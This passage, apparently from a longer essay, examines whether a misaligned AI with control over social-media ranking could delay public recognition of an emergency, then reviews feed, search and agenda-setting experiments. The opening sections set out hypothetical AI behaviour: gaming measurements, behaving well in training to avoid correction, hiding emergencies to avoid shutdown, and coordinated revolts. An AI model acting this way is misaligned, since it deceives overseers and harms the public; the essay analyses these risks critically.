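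An AI with access to ranking would also need a reason to suppress something. Christiano describes two ways an AI might acquire a dangerous aim. If developers train it on measured results, it may learn to score well by interfering with the measurements. Or it may end up with some arbitrary goal and perform well in training so that its developers do not change it. Either kind of AI could have a reason to delay public recognition if recognition would lead people to shut it down. Christiano calls these outcomes plausible but puts their probability at "tens of percent", and he expects that clear experimental evidence would probably appear first if the problems are real. Premise 1 therefore requires both much wider delegation and an AI with such an aim, and the evidence for the first is far better.

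Delegation would make suppression by humans easier too. An owner who wants to suppress a story today needs engineers, who can refuse or talk to journalists. If AI agents did the work, fewer people would have to know. Premises 2, 3, 5 and 6 would be just as relevant, because a demoted post reaches the same number of people whoever ordered the demotion. Anyone who worries about an AI hiding an emergency therefore has at least as much reason to worry about an owner using obedient AI to hide one.

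### One platform or several

An AI that controlled one platform might be able to delay recognition of a crisis in a town where most people get their local news from that platform. To delay recognition across a country, it would probably need to influence several large platforms at once, because many people use more than one. During the Ferguson protests, for example, Tufekci saw the news on Twitter while Facebook was showing her posts about the Ice Bucket Challenge.

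The probability that a misaligned AI would control ranking on several platforms at once depends mostly on whether the failures are connected. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance of this failure on each of three platforms. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the same cause always produced all three, it would be one in ten.

Christiano argues that AI failures could be connected because the most capable systems might all have the same flaw. In the world he imagines, one misbehaving AI is not usually a serious problem, because other AIs would oppose it or alert people. That changes if many of them would turn on humans once they expected to succeed. He compares this to a revolt or a coup, in which nobody wants to move alone but each person may join once enough others have. A war or another shock could weaken human control and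 start a cascade. Developers might get a warning from smaller failures first, but Christiano worries that training an AI never to repeat a small failure could teach it to act only when it can do something bigger.

One reason to doubt that this would happen with ranking is that the companies do not all use the same models. YouTube's agents run on Gemini, X adapted its feed model from Grok-1, and Meta built its agent on an internal framework. A flaw in one need not appear in the others, although similar training methods could produce similar flaws. The companies are also rivals, and any of them would gain from exposing a competitor that was hiding a disaster. Suppression may also need more complete cooperation than a revolt, which can succeed even if some people stay out of it. If one big platform carried the news as usual, most of the country could still learn of the disaster from it. In 2023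 Christiano himself thought that people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system of the time turned against them at once.

Rankers on different platforms could also fail together without anyone planning it. If people everywhere avoid a certain kind of bad news, rankers trained on their behaviour may learn to show less of it at every company. This seems to be the most likely way for rankers to fail at the same time, but it is not covert control. A government is the most likely source of deliberate suppression on several platforms, since it can give all of them the same order. A misaligned AI would be more likely to suppress news on several platforms if rival companies began to get their coding agents from one supplier, because a flaw in one model could then affect all of their feeds.

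## Facebook's voter-turnout and emotional-contagion experiments

Premise 2 requires that ranking change what people notice and think important. Facebook ran the two best-known experiments on whether changing a feed affects its users. In 2010 it showed a voting reminder to about 60 million Americans, and in 2012 it withheld some emotional posts from users' feeds. Both experiments are more than a decade old. They measured whether people voted and which words they wrote, not attention to a crisis, so they are only indirect evidence about Premise 2.

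### A reminder with friends' faces

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran a voter-turnout experiment on every American adult who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes three groups. The largest, of 60,055,176 people, saw a notice at the top of the News Feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked the button, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 people saw the same notice without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no notice.

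The pictures raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" from 17.96 to 20.04 per cent. But people may click such a button to look good to their friends, so the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the notice with faces than among people who saw no notice. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.72 points.

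People who saw the plain notice voted at the same rate as people who saw nothing, but the margin of error was about 0.55 percentage points, so the notice may have had some effect. Adding friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 points over the plain notice, which suggests that people responded more to seeing their friends vote than to the information. If the same is true of emergencies, hiding signs that other people are worried could matter as much as hiding the facts.

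The experiment shows the effect of prompting people, though, not of hiding news from them. Facebook added a notice in the most prominent place on the page and removed no news from anyone's feed. People in the control group could still learn about the election from television, campaigns and relatives. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of hiding something that users had not heard about elsewhere.

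### How 0.39 points became 340,000 votes

An effect of 0.39 points means one extra voter for every 256 people who see the notice. An ordinary experiment with 10,000 people in each group would probably miss it, because with turnout near 50 per cent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points. Facebook's groups were so large that the effect was detectable and added up to many votes.

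Multiplying 0.39 per cent by 60 million gives 234,000 votes. Bond and his co-authors put the direct effect at only about 60,000, because they assumed that the notice had no effect on users they could not match to a voting record. They had records from 13 states, with about 40 per cent of the country's registered voters, and scaled up from there:

0.0039 × 6.2 million matched users who saw the faces ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000

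The researchers attribute another 280,000 votes to the influence of friends. The average user had 149 Facebook friends, about ten of whom counted as close because they interacted often with the user on the site. Since Facebook had assigned the notices at random, the researchers could compare people whose close friends had seen the faces with people whose close friends had seen no notice. Each close friend who saw the faces raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect. Some of this influence may have come through conversations away from Facebook.

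The total of 340,000 additional votes was about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population, and the part that came through friends is uncertain. To see how large an effect could appear by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the records of who had seen which message. In 95 per cent of the shuffles, the apparent effect of a close friend fell between −0.18 and 0.17 percentage points. The estimate from the actual data lies just outside that range. Chance alone could have produced an apparent gain of roughly 200,000 votes.

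### The presidential election of 2012

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a follow-up on the day of the 2012 presidential election. This time Facebook tested a banner above the feed separately from stories within the feed that told people which friends had voted. It assigned 96 per cent of users to receive both, 1 per cent neither, and the rest one of the two. The researchers matched about 15 million users to voting records.

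Turnout was 74.08 per cent in the group assigned to both and 73.91 per cent in the group assigned to neither. The 0.17-point difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). This adjustment is a normal way to reduce noise, but it is a little worrying that the finding depends on it even with 15 million people in the sample.

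A smaller effect than in 2010 would not be surprising, because presidential campaigns already reach most people who might vote and the 2012 estimate includes users who never logged in that day. Scaling up by the same method, Jones and colleagues estimate 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through close friends, or 270,000 in all.

The stories within the feed are closer to what a ranking system controls. They raised turnout by an estimated 0.10 percentage points, and the banner raised it by an estimated 0.12, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Jones and his co-authors suspect that the stories were weaker because they had to compete with everything else in the feed. They base this on the effects on friends. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, while a close friend assigned to the stories made almost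 no difference.

Facebook also tested a change to ranking itself that year. According to Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014), Facebook data scientist Solomon Messing moved news stories shared by friends to the top of 1.9 million users' feeds before the election. In a survey afterwards, occasional Facebook users in the test said they paid more attention to government, and the share who said they had voted rose from 64 per cent to more than 67 per cent.

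This turnout test is the most relevant to premise 2, because it used ranking and asked people about their attention, but it relies on self-reports. In the 2010 experiment, adding faces to the notice raised "I Voted" clicks about five times as much as it raised actual voting, so a three-point rise in claimed turnout may correspond to a much smaller rise in votes.

### Withholding emotional posts

Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist who had worked on the 2010 experiment, also ran one that removed posts from feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes this experiment on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English between 11 and 18 January 2012. Some of them saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a person loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind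 had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, fixed for each person by their user ID.

Control groups had a similar number of posts removed from their feeds at random. For example, 46.8 per cent of posts contained a positive word, so the right comparison for someone missing 10 per cent of positive posts was someone missing 4.68 per cent of all posts. Without these control groups, the researchers could not have separated the effect of less emotional content from the effect of a shorter feed.

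They then counted the emotional words in what people wrote that week. The table compares each group with its own control group.

| Posts withheld | Positive words, as a share of all words | Negative words, as a share of all words | Total words written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | −0.3% |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative ones in every 10,000. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the two averages differed by one-fiftieth of a standard deviation. If word use follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who lost positive posts would have a lower share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

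Kramer and his co-authors reply that small effects matter on a site as large as Facebook. They estimate that even a d of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This argument is less convincing for emotion than for turnout. Extra votes are counted together to decide an election, but it isn't clear what combined effect hundreds of thousands of slightly gloomier phrases have when so many different people write them. The drop in total words may matter more for the spread of news, since people who write less also pass less on.

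The treatment was also weak. A withheld post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear the next time the person loaded the feed. A post with an independent 50 per cent chance of omission on each load would be missing from three loads in a row only one time in eight. Anyone who wanted to hide a story would omit it every time, so persistent suppression could have larger effects than the tiny ones in this experiment.

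### Whether word counts measure mood

The researchers classified posts with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list. "I'm not happy" would count as positive, and a kind message of condolence could count as negative. Random errors like these would make the groups look more alike, so the real effect on the tone of people's writing could be larger than the measured one.

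People can change their tone without changing how they feel. Someone whose friends all seem miserable may put off announcing a promotion. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But tact could produce that pattern too. They also point out that the program's word counts correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. That supports using the counts to compare people in general, but it does not establish that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in mood, and the researchers did not ask these users how they felt. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can slightly change what people write, but much weaker evidence that it changed their emotions.

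### The dispute over consent

The public learned of the experiment when the paper came out in June 2014, almost two and a half years after Facebook ran it. Many people were furious, and Mother Jones reports that Jeffrey Hancock, a Cornell University researcher on the project, needed police protection. The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. This stretches the usual meaning of informed consent, since users did not know about the experiment and could not decline to take part. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme for protecting research subjects, on the grounds that Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

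In July the journal published a statement by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He explained that the journal follows the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects, which normally calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it. Verma defended the decision to publish the paper and did not retract it, but he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and opting out.

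The people in the turnout experiment had not agreed to take part either; National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* describes them as taking part "unwittingly". But those who saw the voting notice could see what Facebook was showing them. The emotion experiment withheld posts, and it shows that a platform could do this to hundreds of thousands of people for a week without the public finding out. It was not covert control, because Facebook itself ran the experiment. The omissions were also random and brief, so users had little reason to become suspicious.

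### Zittrain's warning about "digital gerrymandering"

In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, uses the 2010 result to imagine how Facebook could sway an election. In his hypothetical, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, prefers one candidate in a close race. Facebook can predict people's politics from the pages they "like", so Zuckerberg shows a voting prompt to everyone except the users likely to support the other side. Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering, meaning that a company selects what people see to serve its own agenda instead of theirs.

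The experiments allow a rough estimate of how well this might work. Let N be the number of voters who see the prompt, e its effect on turnout, and p the share of them who prefer the favoured candidate. Leaving out effects through friends, the candidate gains a net

N × e × (2p − 1)

votes. If the prompt reaches a million voters in one state and 60 per cent of them prefer the candidate, the effect measured in 2010 would give a net gain of 0.0039 × 1,000,000 × 0.2 = 780 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. With the 0.24 points measured in 2012, the gain would be 480 votes, which would have fallen short. Better targeting would help a lot, since at 90 per cent the gains would be 3,120 and 1,920. Zittrain's scenario is therefore plausible in an extremely close race and would make no difference in most others.

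The voting reminder could favour one side even if Facebook showed it to everybody. Mother Jones notes that Facebook's users were disproportionately young, female and urban, and infers that an even-handed reminder in 2012 probably brought out more supporters of Barack Obama than of Mitt Romney.

Nextgov's *How Facebook Could Tilt the 2016 Election* (2016) quotes a Facebook spokesman who called the company neutral and promised that it would not use its products to influence how people vote. But that March, employees had voted to ask Zuckerberg what responsibility Facebook had "to help prevent President Trump in 2017". The question shows that some staff had considered taking sides. It also leaked to the press within weeks, which suggests that a plot involving many employees would be hard to keep secret.

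Zittrain considers fear of a backlash the most important safeguard, because users who felt betrayed could leave. But he doubts it would be enough. A personal feed has no standard version to compare it with, and the people with the best reason to complain would be those who never saw the prompt.

Events in Iceland partly support him. Grassegger (2018), in *Facebook's Voter Button decided an election*, describes how a lawyer at the country's media regulator saw a voting button on the morning of the 2017 parliamentary election and asked online whether everyone had it. Her boss did not, although her boss's husband did. People noticed the uneven treatment within hours but could not find out what explained it. Facebook blamed notification settings and old versions of the app, and would not say who had seen the button. Grassegger gives no evidence that the button changed the result, despite his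 headline, and he concedes that its effect cannot be determined without more information from the company.

Facebook also failed to disclose other details about its use of the voting button. In 2012, software bugs may have kept the button from millions of Americans. Facebook told Mother Jones that the distribution had been random, but outsiders could not check this. *Platform transience* (Barrett and Kreiss, 2019) reports that Facebook's public announcements did not explain in which countries and elections it had used the button after 2014, or what determined who got it.

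Zittrain does not want a law against digital gerrymandering, because he thinks the First Amendment rightly protects a company's choices about how to present information. He would rather use tax breaks or legal immunities to persuade platforms to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. These platforms would promise not to personalise feeds for ideological ends, keep records of how they used personal data, and let people switch to an unpersonalised version. Brookings (2014) calls this "a big ask" of companies that depend on secret algorithms.

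It would also be less effective against an AI than against an owner. The promise would bind the company, but an AI could alter the feed without the company's knowledge. Switching off personalisation could reveal a story that the AI had hidden from selected people, but not one it had demoted for everyone.

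## What experiments on feed algorithms have found

Facebook's 2010 and 2012 experiments measured votes and the words people wrote. Later researchers have tested ranking more directly, but their results can seem contradictory because they measured different outcomes: exposure, clicks, issue priorities (a measure of salience), and settled attitudes such as party loyalty and feelings about opposing voters. Premise 2 is mainly about priorities, which can stay the same when exposure changes.

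### Amplification depends on the baseline

Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets from a ranking system, measured against a stated baseline. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, use a chronological feed as the baseline. This shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Their measure amounts to

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the item ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw it) − 1

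Suppose 3 per cent of people with ranked feeds see the nurse's report about tap water, compared with 2 per cent of people with chronological feeds. The report's amplification is then 50 per cent. But if the ranking system would have shown it to 6 per cent of people before somebody changed a setting, the change halved the report's reach. A platform accused of burying the story could still truthfully say that its algorithm had amplified it.

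Measuring suppression ideally means comparing a feed with what it would have shown without interference, which outsiders usually can't observe. They can observe a chronological feed, but it isn't neutral, since it favours accounts that post often, for example. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, add that a ranking algorithm gradually changes chronological feeds too, because people follow accounts it has shown them and write the kind of posts it rewards. If an algorithm had hidden a subject for months, the subject might therefore become rarer in chronological feeds as well, and comparing the two would understate the suppression.

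### Exposure

When Twitter began to rank its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological version. Huszár and his co-authors, several of whom worked at Twitter, compared these users with a random 4 per cent who had the ranked version. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

"Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter" examined tweets by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases to more than three times its reach in a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained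 less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that social media algorithms favour political extremes.

Huszár and colleagues found no association between party and amplification when they looked at politicians one at a time. The individual and party results differ because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people through chronological feeds and 200 through ranked ones, an amplification of 100 per cent each. If they reach the same 100 people chronologically but two separate groups of 200 after ranking, their party's reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 per cent. If they reach separate groups chronologically and the same 200 people after ranking, their party's reach doesn't change. Similarly, an auditor who checked posts about an emergency one by one could miss a change in how many people saw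 at least one of them, which is what matters for public recognition.

Ranking made less difference to the reach of news articles. By one set of ratings, it amplified tweets linking to left-leaning outlets by 12 per cent and those linking to right-leaning outlets by slightly more. All these figures are probably too low, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had shared.

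In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all of the tweets without being told which were which. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

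People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, but they rated its political tweets lower than those in their chronological feeds. Milli and her co-authors also simulated a feed of tweets people said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Such a feed could also leave out an emergency if people asked for less bad news.

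These studies show that ranking changes exposure, but they don't show that it accounts for most of what people see. In a review of research on misinformation, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues dispute the claim that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to false and inflammatory content. They find that this exposure is low on average and concentrated among a small group who are strongly motivated to seek it out. If news of an emergency works the same way, ranking would have less effect on people who already suspect a problem and look for information than on everyone else.

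### Clicks

A post can lose clicks because of its position, even when it is still on the screen. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this with screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts. They showed 585 American Reddit users three screens of ten posts each and asked them to pick one to three posts per screen that they would like to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the appeal of the post.

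Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would pick it by about 40 per cent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the loss of readers was smaller. The raw counts imply that people picked the top post on about 36 per cent of screens and a post in the bottom half on about 23 per cent, a loss of roughly a third.

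Only 27 of the 585 participants (4.6 per cent) said that position had influenced their choices, while 94 per cent mentioned content. This is some evidence that people don't notice how much ranking influences them. But content did matter. The odds that a participant would pick a post rose by about 40 per cent if it was about a topic she had said she was interested in, and roughly doubled if it came from a forum she had said she visited.

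A post's position had no detectable effect on whether people found it relevant to them, trustworthy or well made. This counts against the idea that a high rank makes a subject seem important. However, participants rated only posts they had seen, so the result doesn't cover people who never see a post. Whether a post "feels personally relevant" is also a different question from whether its subject is a serious problem for the country.

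The drop in clicks could be larger in a real feed, because Chan and colleagues showed everyone all ten posts and required them to choose at least one. On a phone, someone may never scroll to the fortieth post. Some people also avoided bad news for their own reasons. Of 84 participants who explained in their own words why they had passed over a post, 24 mentioned being tired of politics and five said the post was too sad.

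### Issue priorities

The best evidence on priorities comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because any user could choose between the two. About a quarter of the 4,965 people they surveyed at the end had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

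| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Republican-favoured issues as priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

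Switching the algorithm on raised the priority that people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). The interval is wide and this was one of many outcomes, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But an index combining all the questions on policy and current events also moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, a shift that would rarely occur by chance. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change detectably.

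Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feeds and 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic ones, where posts by entertainment accounts and political activists took much of their place. The algorithm slightly increased the share of posts about politics, so it did not hide public affairs in general. It would probably have ranked a newspaper's report on contaminated water low, but might have ranked an activist's furious post about that report high.

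This result differs from that of Huszár and his co-authors, who found that ranking slightly amplified news articles. Between the two studies, Musk bought the company and its algorithm changed. The teams also measured news differently. Huszár's team included any tweet that linked to a news article, such as one by an activist, whereas Gauthier's team counted posts by the news organisations themselves. An algorithm can therefore demote publishers' posts without demoting their stories when other people share them.

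Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The combined index rose by 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the range of chance. It would have fallen by about 0.12 if switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on. About three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

Gauthier and his co-authors attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led her to, so she keeps seeing much of what it used to recommend.

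This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who deliberately avoid recommendations may react to them more strongly.

### The Facebook and Instagram study

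Before the experiment on X, the main evidence on feeds and political attitudes came from a study that Guess and colleagues published in 2023. Academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign. According to Gauthier and his co-authors, this considerably changed the political content those users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. University College Dublin notes that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though Meta says it had no right to approve the results before publication.

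The later dispute is about which version of Facebook's algorithm the study tested. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the study did not account for temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. According to their analysis, these changes systematically reduced the misinformation that users saw. Facebook made 63 such changes to the feed in 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, and the public does not know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did. If the critics are right, the study partly compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm.

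*Science* published the criticism with a reply from the study's researchers. Courthouse News reports that Meta told the journal's editor-in-chief that it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The criticism seems strong for exposure to misinformation, which Bagchi's team measured. It is weaker against the finding on attitudes. Facebook's usual algorithm might have had a larger effect than the cautious one, but a change in what people saw does not show that their opinions would have changed too.

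The study also had a limit unrelated to its timing. It changed the feeds of individual users while most of their friends kept ranked feeds and continued writing posts for those feeds. Milli and her co-authors point out that this design cannot measure how an algorithm influences attitudes by changing what everyone writes.

### Settled attitudes

Switching feeds on Facebook or X did not change how much people disliked the other party, but moving one kind of post within the feed did. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. *Science* published a later version in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed before they saw it and sent the posts to a server, where a language model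 scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile political posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Demotion cut exposure to these posts by 91 per cent, although people who scrolled far enough could still find them.

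The researchers asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the average rating by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. Piccardi and colleagues equate the first change with three years of rising hostility in American politics. But its confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, which by the same conversion is a few months to almost six years. The researchers measured this the day after the experiment, and how long the effect lasts is unknown. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

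About three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they had installed the extension themselves. The demotion also did not significantly change how often people liked or shared posts, so a company that watched only its engagement figures might not notice a similar change.

One of these experiments came technically closer than the others to suppressing a subject. Outside researchers used a browser extension and a language model to recognise politically hostile posts by their meaning and demote them in real time, which added only about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The same tool could look for posts about poisoned water instead, and an AI with access to a platform's own ranking system would not need the extension to demote them.

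### Search results

In *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favourable to one candidate at the top. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more, and that many people did not notice the bias.

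These shifts are far larger than any effect in the feed experiments, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. Some of the participants were Americans reading about an Australian election, so they had little prior knowledge to weigh against the pages they found. Participants also gave their opinions straight after a single session. In a real campaign, voters also hear from friends, television and the candidates, and a search engine may not favour one side so consistently.

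A 2021 experiment by Tim Draws and colleagues tested whether the order of results was responsible. They gave people equally balanced sets of results on disputed topics and varied only which side came first. Opinions changed by about the same amount whatever the order, and an exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view that was most common in the pages they opened. This fits what Chan's team found on Reddit, where position influenced what people chose to read but not what they thought of it. If so, the main effect of a low rank is to keep people from reading something.

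A new emergency may resemble the Australian election more than an American one, because most people who search for it will begin with no firm opinion.

### How the findings fit together

The results from Facebook and X are compatible if an algorithm has most of its effect when people start using it. The participants in the Facebook study already used ranked feeds, so switching the ranking off might have come too late to change much. However, the same result would appear if Facebook's algorithm had never influenced political attitudes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it, but such users would be hard to find.

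The results also depend on which attitudes researchers measure. On X, opinions about current issues changed within weeks, but party loyalty did not. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that an algorithm can influence how people prioritise issues without changing their political identity. This moderately supports premise 2, which does not require anyone to change parties. In the same collection of comments, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift was probably a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting. The direction of the effect may therefore differ elsewhere.

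The difference between Piccardi's result and Gauthier's may come from how much of the feed each team changed. Switching between chronological and algorithmic feeds changes thousands of posts at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi's team changed only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Deliberate suppression would be similarly narrow, so experiments that replace the whole feed may understate its potential effect.

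If the explanation about followed accounts is right, the effects of suppression could also outlast it. People who saw nothing about an emergency for two months would not have started following the doctors, reporters and residents who were posting about it, so their feeds could remain short of such posts after the suppression ended. Nobody has tested this, and an alarming enough event might lead people to find those accounts within hours.

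In these experiments, the algorithm made inflation and immigration somewhat more or less prominent, but these were familiar subjects that people could hear about anywhere. None of the experiments hid a specific event. Hiding a new event could have a larger effect, because people can't prioritize something they have never heard of. But it could have almost no effect if one television bulletin or one message from a relative is enough to inform them.

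Piccardi's method would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could pick a harmless event, such as a sporting upset or the discovery of a comet, and demote every post about it for a random half of the participants. After a week they could ask everyone whether and where they had heard of it, and whether they thought most other people knew. Doing this with a real emergency would be much harder to justify, because the experiment might keep someone from seeing a warning they needed.

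## How coverage shapes which problems people think important

None of the feed experiments hid a specific event, but studies of newspapers and television have come closer. Researchers have edited news programmes, arranged for magazines to publish articles in randomly chosen weeks, and studied disasters that struck while American networks were covering the Olympic Games.

Most of this research concerns agenda setting, the influence of coverage on which issues people think important. A week of front-page stories about crime, for example, may convince readers that crime is urgent without changing their minds about longer prison sentences. Bernard Cohen, a political scientist, wrote in 1963 that the press is often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

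A recent German study fits the first half of Cohen's remark. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with the news site Focus Online, each with more than 3,000 people. They compared the effects of true and false stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories had large effects on readers' factual beliefs but almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments did not test the second half of the remark because they did not vary the amount of coverage.

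### Voters and the news in 1968

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) is the founding study of agenda setting, conducted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate and asked each one which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention each issue got in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied most of the town's political news.

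The correlation between the news outlets' emphasis on issues and the voters' was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the study's tables list only five main issues, and the two that got most of the coverage, foreign policy and law and order, could account for much of the correlation.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that the correlations do not prove agenda setting. Editors might have been writing about whatever readers already cared about. That seems unlikely for these voters, since none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. But editors and voters might both have been reacting to the same events. The Vietnam War would have worried people in 1968 even if newspapers had given it less space.

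The study also found that voters with different loyalties shared priorities. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred candidate.

### Experiments that changed the news

Testing whether coverage causes concern requires changing the coverage. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch recordings of the previous evening's network news on four consecutive days. Participants did not know that the researchers had edited the recordings, adding old reports about one national problem and removing other stories to make room.

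In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of reports about weaknesses in America's defences, spread over four days, and 15 people saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight problems beforehand and second a day after the last broadcast, while the other group's ranking of defence did not change. In a second experiment, viewers who saw reports about pollution moved it from fifth to second, and viewers who saw reports about defence moved it from sixth to fourth. Eight stories about inflation had no detectable effect, probably because participants had already given inflation an average score of 18.5 out of 20 for importance.

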